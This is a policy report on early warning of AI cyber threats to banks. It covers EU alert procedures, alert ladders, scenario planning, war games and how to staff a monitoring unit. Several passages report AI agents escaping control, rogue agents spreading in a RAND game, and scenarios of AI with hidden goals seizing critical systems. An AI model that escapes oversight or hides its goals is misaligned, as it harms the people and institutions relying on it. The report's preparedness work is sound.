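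The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires more than half of the panel's members to approve an alert, which means at least 31 of 60. Once the AI Office considers the alert complete, it has two weeks to launch a measure or close the alert. It can demand documents, evaluate the model or request changes from the developer. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an alert can also lead the Commission to designate a model as posing a systemic risk, which places extra duties on its developer.

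Bertuzzi (2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, during the year before the Commission's own enforcement powers began. But the Commission did not appoint the panel until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months.

There is no public record of a qualified alert up to early December 2026. The panel held a special meeting about escaped agents on 9 October, 88 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, published on 25 November, reports that members contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, but does not mention an alert. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission was planning formal proceedings, but that a spokesperson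 told reporters in December it had so far only sent such requests.

An alert might have changed little in this case. The AI Office did not need one to request information from developers, and had sent its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An information request also counts as a measure, so the Office can respond to even a grave alert by only requesting information. Its powers over internal models are also uncertain. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents.

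A supervisor copying this design should keep the deadline but make it easier to raise a first alert. A third of the panel can already authorise a member to ask for an information request. The same share could be enough for a low-level alert, while stronger alerts could require a majority.

### A ladder of alert levels

Having several alert levels lets the supervisor start less burdensome measures at a low probability and save more burdensome ones for stronger evidence, instead of having to choose between doing nothing and doing everything. The ladder below is for an AI capability that threatens banks, and p is the probability that the capability will arrive before the slowest important bank is ready. The figures are illustrative.

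| Level | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Action | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Check** | p above 2% (cost 0.5, loss avoided 25) | Supervisor's head of testing | 5 working days | Request the developer's test records and repeat the main test | Testing stops once the result is clear |
| **2. Prepare** | p above 10% (cost 5, loss avoided 50) | Head of bank supervision | 1 week | Tell banks privately to begin preparing | A second letter tells them to stop |
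| **3. Restrict** | p above 30% (cost 12, loss avoided 40) | Head of the authority | 72 hours | Ask the developer to limit the model to trusted partners | Lapses after 30 days unless renewed |
| **4. Emergency** | A confirmed attack, or theft of the model | Government crisis committee | 24 hours | Have exposed banks close non-essential remote access | Lapses after 72 hours unless renewed |

The 57% estimate would trigger level 3, even at the bottom of its range. The supervisor should be able to skip levels, because a developer's report may raise an estimate from 1% to 40% in a day.

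Recipients may decide not to act, but they should record their reasons and set a date to review the decision. If a recipient misses the deadline, the decision should pass to a named deputy. The threshold for cancelling an alert should be lower than the one for raising it, so that small changes in the estimate do not make banks start and stop preparing. For example, the supervisor could raise level 2 at 10% and cancel it only after two estimates below 7%.

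For an open-weight model, the supervisor may have to use level 3 to ask for a delay at a lower probability than for other models, because once the model is released, the supervisor can prevent almost none of the loss.

Response time includes the time recipients take to decide. If banks need six months and the authority takes three weeks to reach level 2, the warning has to come almost seven months ahead. War games can show whether recipients would meet their deadlines.

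## Using scenarios to prepare decisions

Some responses take longer to prepare than any warning is likely to allow, and scenarios help a supervisor choose those responses in advance. A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future. The supervisor writes several and checks how each option would perform in all of them. If an option works in every scenario, the supervisor can adopt it without waiting for a forecast.

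### The procedure

1. State the decision, who will make it and by when. "Should banks have to repair serious software flaws within three days?" is specific enough, but "How should we respond to AI?" is not.
2. List everything that could change the answer, such as how good attackers' models are or how much authority banks give to AI agents.
3. Pick the few drivers that matter most and are least certain. Drivers that matter but are fairly certain go into the background of every future.
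4. Combine the uncertain drivers into three to five futures that are consistent and clearly different.
5. Test every option in every future.
6. Name the signposts that would show which future is arriving. They are indicators, and the supervisor chooses them like any others.

Step 4 can involve many combinations. Five drivers with two possible outcomes each make 2⁵ = 32. Experts can reduce this number by comparing outcomes from different drivers two at a time, because each pair they reject as implausible rules out the eight combinations that contain it.

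### Britain's five futures for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science used this method in *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025). It built the scenarios quickly for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023, with advice from more than 70 experts. The office grouped 27 uncertainties into five: capability, access, safety, use and global cooperation. It cut the 32 combinations to 13 by ruling out implausible pairs, and experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting, rather than most likely. The office left new UK policies out of all five scenarios so that officials could add a policy and see what it changed.

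GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) rewrote the set of scenarios. It made job losses from AI a sixth uncertainty, because a country can use AI widely without losing many jobs. Each scenario is scored from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each uncertainty.

| Future | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow Burn** | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
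| **Open Frontier** | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| **Augmented Growth** | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| **Transformation Economy** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| **Take-Off** | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

A scenario with more capable AI can have less cybercrime. In Open Frontier, progress slows, but open-weight models nearly catch up with closed ones, and criminals use AI to run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. In Transformation Economy, AI can do most remote work, but open-weight models are about 18 months behind closed ones. The danger in Take-Off comes from the leading AI system, which has hidden goals and already controls critical systems.

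A supervisor should therefore be careful about which futures it leaves out. When Britain's health department adapted the set for its own planning, it kept only the three futures with more advanced AI, because it saw the question as how to use such AI, not whether it would exist. A bank supervisor that made the same choice would leave out Open Frontier, one of the worst futures for banks.

### Which assumptions held

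The first edition listed events in 2025 that might lead to particular futures, and we can compare some of them with what happened. One was that authoritarian states would begin to sell capable AI services worldwide at competitive prices, which China's DeepSeek roughly did in January 2025. The assumptions that a few companies would stay at or near the frontier and that their models would keep improving have also held.

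Other assumptions failed. In one future, a conflict disrupted the supply of advanced chips, which did not happen in 2025. In another, a shortage of data centres pushed developers towards narrow, specialised systems. In reality, the largest technology companies spent far more on data centres, and developers continued to improve general models. A third future depended on a major breakthrough in model design. Rapid progress continued, but GO-Science credits much of it to new ways of training existing kinds of model, especially training them to reason before answering.

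The most important failure was in the scenario with the least progress, AI Disappoints, in which AI systems in 2030 still struggled with multi-step tasks and usually needed close supervision. By February 2026, the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a success rate of about 50%. GO-Science replaced this scenario with Slow Burn, in which AI improves more slowly but still becomes substantially more capable than it was in 2026. A supervisor that had used AI Disappoints as its mildest case would have been planning for a future that was no longer possible.

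The new edition will be harder to check. In both of its slower scenarios, progress slows only after 2028, so capability scores cannot distinguish them from the others before then. Better signposts for the next two years are the gap between open-weight and closed models and how much authority firms give AI agents, because these could differ between scenarios sooner. Some of the new edition's evidence is also dated. For example, it cites a seven-month doubling time for task length, although recent measurements suggest about four months.

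### The OECD's trajectories

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a working paper for the OECD, concentrate on capability alone. They describe four trajectories:

- Progress stalls, and AI in 2030 can do tasks that take people hours, with a lot of human support.
- Progress slows, and AI can do well-defined tasks that take hours or days.
- Progress continues, and AI can do many professional tasks that take a month.
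- Progress accelerates, and AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks.

They rate each trajectory on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. This allows for uneven progress, which they explore in variants such as "Forgetful AI" and "Digital-Only AI". Using evidence up to October 2025, they cannot rule out any of the four trajectories and give none of them a probability.

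The British set has no scenario like the first trajectory, in which AI stops improving. A supervisor that wants to know whether a rule would be wasteful in that case has to use the OECD's scenario, and should start the stall from today's higher level of AI capability.

The third trajectory, "progress continues", is slower than its name suggests. It has models reaching month-long tasks by 2030. A working month is about 160 hours, or 3.7 doublings from 12 hours. At four months per doubling, models that could do 12-hour tasks in February 2026 would reach month-long tasks by about May 2027. The comparison is rough, because the 12-hour figure covers software tasks and most professional work is less tidy. But a supervisor that tested its rules only against this trajectory could be planning for AI that improves more slowly than the current trend.

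The two sets also overlap too much to confirm each other. GO-Science cites the OECD paper, lists Hobbs among its outside experts and describes some capabilities in almost the same words. The paper also contributed to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, according to the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, so agreement among the three documents adds little evidence.

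### AI 2027 and a pace of 75%

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, tells one story almost month by month. A fictional American developer has AI that surpasses its best programmers by March 2027, and AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. The story then splits into two endings, depending on whether developers race on or slow down. The authors considered 2027 a particularly likely year for these events, but their median estimates were somewhat later.

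The story is unusually easy to check because its claims are dated. For example, it predicted that AI agents would score 85% on a standard software engineering test by mid-2025, but the best models scored about 75% that August. A self-assessment published in early 2026 estimated that the measurable quantities had advanced at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the other predictions were on schedule. An outside check would be useful, since the story's authors graded their own work.

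A pace is not the share of predictions that came true. At a pace of 75%, the world takes 12 months to make the progress that the story fits into nine, and a doubling time of three months becomes four. To adjust a date, we divide the time from publication by the pace:

real delay = delay in the story / pace.

In the story, the superhuman programmer arrives 23 months after publication. At 75% of the predicted pace, it would arrive after about 31 months, in autumn 2027. At 65%, it would arrive after about 35 months, in spring 2028. Even a pace well below the predicted one would therefore delay this event by only eight to 12 months.

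The pace may also change. In the story, AI speeds up AI research, so progress accelerates. If that effect is weaker than in the story, later events will slip further than this calculation suggests, and if it is stronger, real events could catch up with the story's timeline. A supervisor can use *AI 2027* to test whether a rule would still work on a very short timeline, but it needs other scenarios too.

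### Testing four rules for banks

Suppose a supervisor is considering four cyber rules. The first would make banks repair serious software flaws within three days. The second would make them keep an offline copy of their core records and practise restoring from it. The third would require a person to approve large payments started by AI agents. The fourth would make banks fund a backup payment network that shares no software with the main one.

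The table shows how each rule performs in three of the British futures. Each result is the loss avoided minus the cost, and all the figures are invented.

| Rule | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | Transformation Economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fast repairs** | 8 − 5 = +3 | 30 − 5 = +25 | 20 − 5 = +15 |
| **Offline copy** | 6 − 4 = +2 | 25 − 4 = +21 | 30 − 4 = +26 |
| **Human approval** | 2 − 10 = −8 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 35 − 10 = +25 |
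| **Backup network** | 3 − 20 = −17 | 45 − 20 = +25 | 15 − 20 = −5 |

Fast repairs and offline copies are worth their cost in all three futures, so the supervisor can adopt them now. Their net benefit is small in Slow Burn, where AI helps defenders find and fix flaws. If offline copies prevented a third less damage than estimated in that future, they would only break even.

The other two rules are each useful in only one future, so they need a trigger. Requiring human approval is useful in Transformation Economy, where banks quickly build AI into payment systems. The signpost is how much AI agents can do without human approval. GO-Science describes an AISI study of more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, new interfaces for finance increasingly let AI transfer assets or trade, not just read data. The supervisor could ask banks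 what share of their payments AI agents start, and introduce the rule when that share reaches, say, 5%.

The backup network is worth building in the Open Frontier scenario, where attackers are strongest. The trigger for building it could be a gap of less than two months between open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks, measured in two successive quarters. But if the network takes 18 months to build, this signal may come too late. The supervisor could pay for the design and obtain the legal powers now, which would shorten the building time.

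As with alerts, the supervisor can calculate the probability above which a rule pays. If the other two futures are equally likely, the backup network loses 11 on average when Open Frontier does not arrive. It breaks even when

25p = 11(1 − p),

which gives a probability of about 31%. The same calculation for human approval gives about 17%. Neither figure is a forecast.

The supervisor should also test the rules in combination, because their effects overlap. For example, a backup network prevents less damage if banks can already restore their records. The supervisor should then test its preferred combination in the Take-Off scenario, where a hostile AI system might have corrupted both the offline copies and the software that checks them.

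### Whether scenarios improve decisions

GO-Science reports that departments use its scenarios widely and often ask for them. This shows that officials like the scenarios, but not that the scenarios improve their decisions.

Most of the direct evidence comes from experiments on judgement. Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made people less likely to be swayed by whether the same facts were presented as gains or losses, and improved the quality of their decisions. Schoemaker (1993) found that working with several scenarios could lead people to give wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which helps because their ranges are usually too narrow. Neither study followed public authorities to see whether their policies turned out better.

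The main objection to scenarios is that readers tend to find a future more likely when it is described in detail, when they should find it less likely. If a story has ten steps, each with an 80% chance of following from the ones before, the whole story has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed this bias with 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The combination cannot be more likely than the suspension alone, but its average estimate was more than three times as high, at 0.47% against 0.14%.

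Writing several scenarios doesn't fully solve the problem. When Tetlock had experts work through scenarios for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), they raised their probability estimates for so many outcomes that the totals came to well over 100%. The open-minded experts, who were normally the better forecasters, were affected most.

Defenders of scenarios reply that scenarios are meant to test options, and that nobody should judge how likely a future is by how vivid its story is. The bank example supports them, because the results in its table depend on only a few features of each future, such as the strength of attackers and the authority of AI agents. The pictures in GO-Science's first edition add nothing to such a test, and the one meant to show a cyberattack on a hospital may make that future seem more likely.

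But officials who receive no probabilities will probably form their own, and a vivid scenario may influence those estimates. The supervisor should therefore have forecasters estimate the probability of each signpost before they read the scenarios, and compare those estimates with the break-even figures. Officials can then read the full scenarios to look for options and weaknesses they had missed. They would have to play a scenario live to find out whether they could carry out those options under pressure.

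## War games and exercises

In a war game, people play the parties to a developing situation and make decisions under the game's rules. In the simplest kind, a tabletop exercise, the players sit in one room while a facilitator tells them what has happened and asks what they will do next. Supervisors can use one to find out how long a plan takes to carry out, which is hard to judge from reading the plan.

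Suppose a plan gives an authority 72 hours to ask a developer to limit a dangerous model. In a war game that tests the plan, the head of the authority asks whether she has the power to do this, and her lawyer needs two days to find out. The testers want to see the developer's records first. The developer wants a confidentiality agreement, which takes three days to negotiate, and reading the records takes another two. If these steps happen one after another, the request goes out after seven days. If the lawyer and the negotiators start together, it goes out after five. The authority would meet its deadline only if it had settled the legal question and signed the agreement in advance.

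Each office's part of this plan looks reasonable by itself, so someone who only read the plan would probably approve it. Players also discover when information reaches the wrong person. For example, the testers may have a result on Monday, but the head of bank supervision doesn't hear of it until Thursday.

### What officials lacked in recent exercises

Financial authorities have begun to rehearse for AI attacks. The Bank of England planned an exercise for December 2026 on how the authorities would coordinate during several frontier AI incidents at once, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). In October, an industry group simulated disruption at a global cloud provider, and the Bank's 2027 cyber resilience stress test will include a frontier AI scenario. The G7 finance ministers agreed in October to hold tabletop exercises. Possible scenarios include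 a cyberattack strengthened by AI and an attack on AI infrastructure, according to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

The research organisation RAND Europe developed three exercises for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, working with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the findings. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet ministers over two turns. In the first turn, criminals were using a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second, a rival published an open-weight model with the same abilities and few safeguards, so the ministers lost the influence they had through FlowGPT's developer.

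The officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as one. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account. Acting against the developer was awkward, since the government had funded it and would have had to admit a mistake. National agencies did not know how exposed critical systems were, so they could not decide which to protect first.

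RAND's American games, called "Day After AGI" exercises, take two hours and need no preparation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can match people at any intellectual task.) Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four runs of one game in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*. Participants play the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. They first learn that a cyberattack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knows who is behind it. A week later in game time, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading worldwide.

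The players' advice depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but they would have needed its help to stop a rogue AI agent, and they saw no way to do both. So they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attackers might control. A bank supervisor can also prepare steps that don't depend on the attacker's identity, which it will rarely know in the first few hours.

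Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report that players' recommendations in another RAND game, *Two Moonshots*, depended on how much time they thought they had. Players who thought the first to build AGI would gain a decisive advantage wanted to bypass the government's usual procedures. An alert should therefore state the expected lead time, or recipients will each assume their own.

The American government held an earlier exercise in June 2024 through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a partnership between companies and the cybersecurity agency CISA. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft site in Virginia, according to CISA. CyberScoop (2024) lists OpenAI, IBM and Palantir among the companies, and the FBI and NSA among the agencies. Participants practised sharing information during a simulated attack on an AI-enabled system. They said such an attack would need a different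 response from an ordinary hack, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024).

Other games cover years of AI development. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and developers that compete to build more powerful AI, and facilitators decide how their actions turn out. Three senior facilitators who looked back on 43 games reported that races between teams were destabilising, that players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and that cybersecurity was critical. These findings are based on the facilitators' judgement, not a count of outcomes.

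The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, runs a game of about four hours that begins when AI is about to take over much of AI research. The roles include the American president, the leading developer and China's leadership, and one player acts for the AI systems, whose aims may differ from those their developer intended. Officials can learn from both games how competition narrows everyone's choices, but a supervisor that wants to test one decision needs a smaller game.

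### A half-day game for a bank supervisor

The designer of a war game first chooses which decision it will test. This game tests whether the supervisor can get banks to prepare for a new cyber capability before criminals have it. The designer can leave out anything that would not affect that decision.

The next step is to assign the roles. The supervisor's own staff should play themselves, since the purpose is to find out what they know and what they can authorise. These players are the head of the authority, the heads of testing and bank supervision, a lawyer and a press officer. Other players represent the national cyber agency, the finance ministry, a large bank, a small bank and the developer. A former employee of a developer would be a good choice to represent the developer. A facilitator, an adjudicator and two notetakers run the game.

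All the players receive one page of opening facts. It can draw on real documents, such as the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), which warned in November of rapid progress in AI agents and open-weight models. For this game, the main facts are invented:

- A developer plans to release a new model on 1 March.
- Open-weight models are about four months behind, so a copy is likely by 1 July.
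- Banks need six months to prepare fully, or six weeks to protect only their payment systems.

The game opens on 1 February. Full preparation would have had to begin by 1 January, so the players must choose what to protect first.

New information then arrives in timed messages called injects. Most go to a single player, because the designer wants to see whom that player tells.

| Clock | Game date | Message | Recipient | Decision it should force |
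|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 1 Feb | The developer reports that its unreleased model beat a human security team in 4 of 10 trials | Head of testing | Whom to tell today, and whether to raise an alert before testing |
| 9:35 | 3 Feb | The developer offers access if the results never reach banks | Lawyer | Sign, bargain or use a legal power |
| 9:55 | 8 Feb | The supervisor's own test confirms the claim | Head of testing | Whether to recommend warning all banks or only the largest, and what they should protect first |
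| 10:15 | 10 Feb | A software supplier to 40 small banks can't start repairs until May | Small bank | Whom to ask for help, and who can give the supplier instructions |
| 10:50 | 12 Feb | The developer will release on 1 March unless it receives a written request within 72 hours | Head of the authority | Whether to ask for a limited release |
| 11:10 | 15 Feb | A newspaper will report a "secret AI warning" in two hours | Press officer | What to tell the public, and any banks that have not been warned |
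| 11:30 | 20 Feb | A foreign developer will publish an open-weight model with the same capability on 1 April | Everyone | What to drop from the plan, and who contacts the developer |
| 11:50 | 2 April | Payments fail at several banks, cause unknown, and another bank wants to disconnect | Head of the authority | Whether to close remote access before anyone confirms an attack |

The last message tests the wording of the alert ladder, which reserves its emergency level for a confirmed attack or a stolen model. If the players wait for confirmation while payments fail, the supervisor should probably change the trigger for that level. An attack one day after the release is plausible. LB.ua reports that in more than 70% of cases in 2026, attackers used a software flaw on or before the day it was published.

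The adjudicator decides what follows from each choice, using rules written before the game. In this game, banks that start protecting their payment systems on 8 February finish on 22 March. Those that wait for the announcement on 20 February finish on 3 April, a day too late. If every large bank is ready, the attack hits the small banks that depend on the slow supplier. When an outcome is uncertain, the adjudicator can roll a ten-sided die, and an action with a 40% chance of success works on a roll of 1 to 4.

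A game of this size doesn't need special software. The US Naval War College used detailed simulations to help adjudicate Global 21, a game with more than 700 participants. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report in *Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age* that the simulations fitted poorly with turn-based play and required extra staff, computers and space. AI may be more useful for playing an attacker. In a war game about China played by members of two US House committees in July 2026, an AI agent trained on published cyber strategies simulated the attacks, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security.

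Every message in an exercise should carry the word "EXERCISE" and travel on a channel with no link to the authority's real alerts. In 1979, a recorded missile-attack scenario went beyond the headquarters of the North American air defence command by mistake, and fighter aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the error in under six minutes. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* warns that AI assistants could now remove such a label when summarising an exercise document.

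The last 50 minutes are for the debrief. Players first write down, alone, what they waited for and what they would have wanted ready a month earlier. The notetakers then show when each piece of information first reached any player and when it reached the person who needed it. The players estimate how long each step would take in reality. The supervisor checks these estimates with the offices concerned and uses the total as the response time when setting alert thresholds.

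### Can role play predict decisions?

Kesten Green, then at Victoria University of Wellington, tested whether role play can forecast the decisions people make in conflicts. For *Forecasting Decisions in Conflict Situations* (2002), he wrote disguised descriptions of six real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and an occupation of a museum by artists. Some participants read a description and chose the most likely decision from a short list. Others played the parties and negotiated, and Green counted the decision they reached as their forecast. He also asked experts in game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, to forecast the decisions.

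| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 99 | 37% |
| Role play | 158 | 64% |

Unaided judgement was about as accurate as guessing. Critics doubted that six conflicts were enough to generalise from and that the game theorists had a fair test. Role play also used about six people for each forecast, while the game theorists worked alone, so some of the gain in accuracy could have come from having more people think about the problem.

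Green replied with a 2005 study of eight conflicts, in which role players were right 62% of the time, about twice as often as game theorists. He and Scott Armstrong then asked people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting it out. In their 2011 results for nine conflicts, students were right 33% of the time and more experienced forecasters 31%, compared with 28% for guessing and 60% for role play. The benefit of role play therefore seems to come from interaction and not just from considering each side's point of view, though this test does not fully rule out an effect of group size.

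A supervisor can use role play to forecast how a developer would respond to a request for delay, but not whether a model will be able to break into a bank, because that doesn't depend on negotiation. Even in forecasting responses, Green's participants had the advantage of choosing from a short list that included the real outcome, while a supervisor may not have thought of what the developer will actually do. It makes sense to repeat the negotiation with different groups. If the developer refuses in seven groups out of ten, the supervisor has good reason to prepare a compulsory power, but this does not mean that the chance of refusal is 70%.

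### How games can mislead

Designers can build their conclusions into a game without meaning to. RAND's notetakers were looking for capabilities and "playbooks" (response plans) that players thought the government needed, so the reports unsurprisingly recommend many of both. Smith and colleagues also chose a scenario in which control over AI had already failed. Players wanted ways to shut down infected machines in that situation, but this is not evidence of how likely the situation is. Shamir and colleagues based the European exercises on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, so the officials' conclusions do not independently support that report.

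An outsider should review the scenario and try to argue for a different ending. Supervisors should also run some games in which the alarm turns out to be false. If every exercise ends in an attack, players learn that the strongest response is always right, and nobody practises cancelling an alert.

Staff are also unlikely to say that a decision would fail once the head of their authority has said she would make it. The facilitator can have everyone write down a decision before the discussion, and ask the most senior person to speak last. The head can also miss one turn, as if she were on a flight, to show whether her deputy knows what to do. Privacy also helps people speak freely, which is why reporters left the room before members played the House game.

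The most common mistake is to quote players' actions as predictions. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, from Faster, Please!, describes six RAND sessions in which players suspected that China had gained a decisive advantage in cyber AI. Many argued for sabotage or other aggressive action, although they knew little about the rival system. Real officials might be more cautious because they would have to live with the consequences, or more aggressive under public pressure.

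Players may also differ from the people they represent. Only 17 of the 50 participants in the four Robot Insurgency games were current or former officials, and 11 of those 17 played in the same session. The other 33 participants were analysts. A finding that no player knew who could shut down a system is much stronger when the players are the people who would handle a real crisis.

### From findings to prepared powers

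A game is of little use if no one acts on its findings. Each failure needs a named owner, a date and a retest that could show the problem still exists. The entries below could follow from the bank game.

| Failure | Remedy | Owner | Due | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers took five days to agree terms for access | Sign a standard agreement with each leading developer that lets the supervisor warn banks | Chief lawyer | 60 days | Request access to a model without notice; testers start within 24 hours |
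| The warning to banks took 12 days | Write the letter now, with blanks for the model and dates | Head of bank supervision | 30 days | New scenario; the letter goes out within a week |
| Nobody could instruct the shared supplier | Ask the finance ministry to bring it under supervision | Head of the authority | 90 days | Ask the supplier for a repair plan within 72 hours |
| The deputy did not know the emergency procedure | Train two deputies | Chief of staff | 30 days | Telephone one of them on a Sunday |

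The retest should use a different scenario, or players will remember the answers. It can also be much smaller than the original game, since one telephone call is enough to find out whether a deputy can make a decision.

Some organisations already turn findings into deadlines or documents. After an exercise with 14 technology executives in April 2026, the US Army intended to test promising tools within 30 to 90 days, according to its article *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. CISA used its 2024 exercise and a second one to write a playbook for AI security incidents, with contributions from about 150 specialists. The G7 authorities plan to use their results to revise their crisis manuals, according to The Indian Express's *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks*. The authorities should then time their response again, because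 a new manual doesn't prove that they respond faster.

Gaps in legal powers take the longest to fix. Britain's Critical Third Parties regime lets the government place the financial system's major technology suppliers under direct oversight. In April 2026, the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that these powers were "sitting unused", according to CNA's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*. A minister expected the first decisions on which companies to include later that year. If the supplier in the bank game were outside the regime, the supervisor could only ask for its help, and it would be too late to change that during an attack.

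A supervisor can draft the orders it is most likely to need, such as one requiring banks to close non-essential remote access. Each draft should state the legal power behind the order, the evidence needed to use that power, who signs the order, when it lapses and how firms can challenge it. Lawyers can then settle most objections in advance and check only the facts on the day. If they find that no existing law supports an order, the supervisor has to ask the legislature for the power and plan on voluntary cooperation until the legislature grants it.

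An official who already has a signed order may use it too readily. The supervisor should leave prepared orders unsigned, require a written reason each time one is used, and include a war game in which the correct decision is not to use one.

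## Setting up the unit: staff, powers and place in government

Scanning, testing and war games give early warning only if the same people do them week after week. A government that sets up a unit for this has to choose its mandate, place in government, powers, staff and budget, then decide who receives its warnings and how often.

### Four bodies compared

The table shows how four existing bodies had settled these questions by December 2026.

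| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISSI | EU AI Office | Singapore's Centre for Strategic Futures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | Test frontier models and inform the government | Test American and foreign models, help write standards | Enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | Look for shocks in any field |
| **Home** | Science department | Commerce Department | European Commission | Prime Minister's Office |
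| **Powers over developers** | None; relies on access agreements | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Can demand documents and evaluate models; the Commission can fine | None |
| **Staff** | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of the UK institute's | More than 125 in 2025, for all its tasks | A small team |
| **Yearly budget** | About $80 million, before new money in autumn 2026 | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan | Part of the Commission's budget | Part of the Prime Minister's Office budget |

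The Associated Press and Transformer give different ratios between the British and American budgets, but they probably describe the same gap. The Associated Press puts the British budget at eight times the American one, or about $80 million against $10 million. Transformer puts it at six times, but counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan as American funding. That raises the American budget to $15 million and implies a British budget of $90 million.

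Singapore set up its centre in 2009 to write scenarios for the whole civil service and train officials in foresight. A general unit like this is more likely to notice, for example, that an energy shortage will change how AI develops, but it cannot test whether a model can break into a network. A government that already has such a unit can ask it to run the open-ended scans and leave the tests to specialists.

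### Mandate, home and powers

A specialist unit has to decide how much to take on besides warning. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that everything the Trump administration's AI Action Plan asks of the American centre would cost $52 million a year across four groups of tasks, before support staff and other costs. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running the tests and monitoring the field would cost $13.7 million. A unit that can borrow other people's tests could therefore do the core warning work for about a quarter of the $52 million.

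A narrow mandate is also easier to check. For a bank supervisor, the mandate could be to warn the head of the authority when an AI capability is likely to arrive before the slowest important bank is ready, and to search for capabilities that nobody has listed.

Where the unit sits in government affects what it can comfortably say. A unit inside a ministry that promotes industry may have to warn about the companies its minister wants to help. Transformer reports that some members of Congress have considered moving the American centre out of Commerce for this reason, perhaps to the Energy Department, which has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. In a later report, IFP prefers to keep it at Commerce, close to the government's experts on chips and export controls. A unit that serves banks probably belongs inside the bank supervisor, which can write to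 every bank on the day of an alert.

Britain's AI Security Institute sits within an ordinary ministry but has had a direct link to the Prime Minister. Jade Leung was both its chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI until the end of September 2026, when she gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) had announced the change a week earlier. She stayed on as vice-chair, but the government had not yet chosen a new adviser. A supervisor should write such a link into at least two people's job descriptions, so that it survives when one of them leaves.

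The unit doesn't need its own power to fine developers or block releases. In *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, Farrell (2026) recommends combining British expertise with European legal powers, since the British institute depends on developers' goodwill. A unit outside the regulator can combine the two through a written agreement that commits the regulator to use its legal rights to information within, say, two days of the unit's request. The unit does need its own right to pass findings to the authorities and firms that have to prepare, because a developer with a veto could stop the unit from warning anyone about a danger it has found.

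### Hiring and paying specialists

AI developers pay much more than governments do. Farrell explains that the British institute can offer technical experts double the regular civil service salary because it counts the cost as research and development, which comes out of the capital budget rather than the budget for running costs. The institute also hires much faster by using "class approvals", which clear a whole category of posts together. Britain's science department, DSIT, reports that the institute has grown to more than 100 technical staff.

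The EU AI Office hires technology specialists on contracts that it renews every year for at most six years. Farrell calls these terms precarious and recommends permanent contracts. The post of lead scientific adviser, which the Office first advertised in late 2024, was still empty in April 2026.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wants experts to join the centre for short "tours of duty", according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. People who have just left a developer know current methods, but they may expect to return there. If the unit replaces everyone every two years, its staff will not know why their predecessors set the thresholds. It makes sense to rotate the test engineers and keep permanent staff for the records, forecasts and contacts with banks.

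### What it costs

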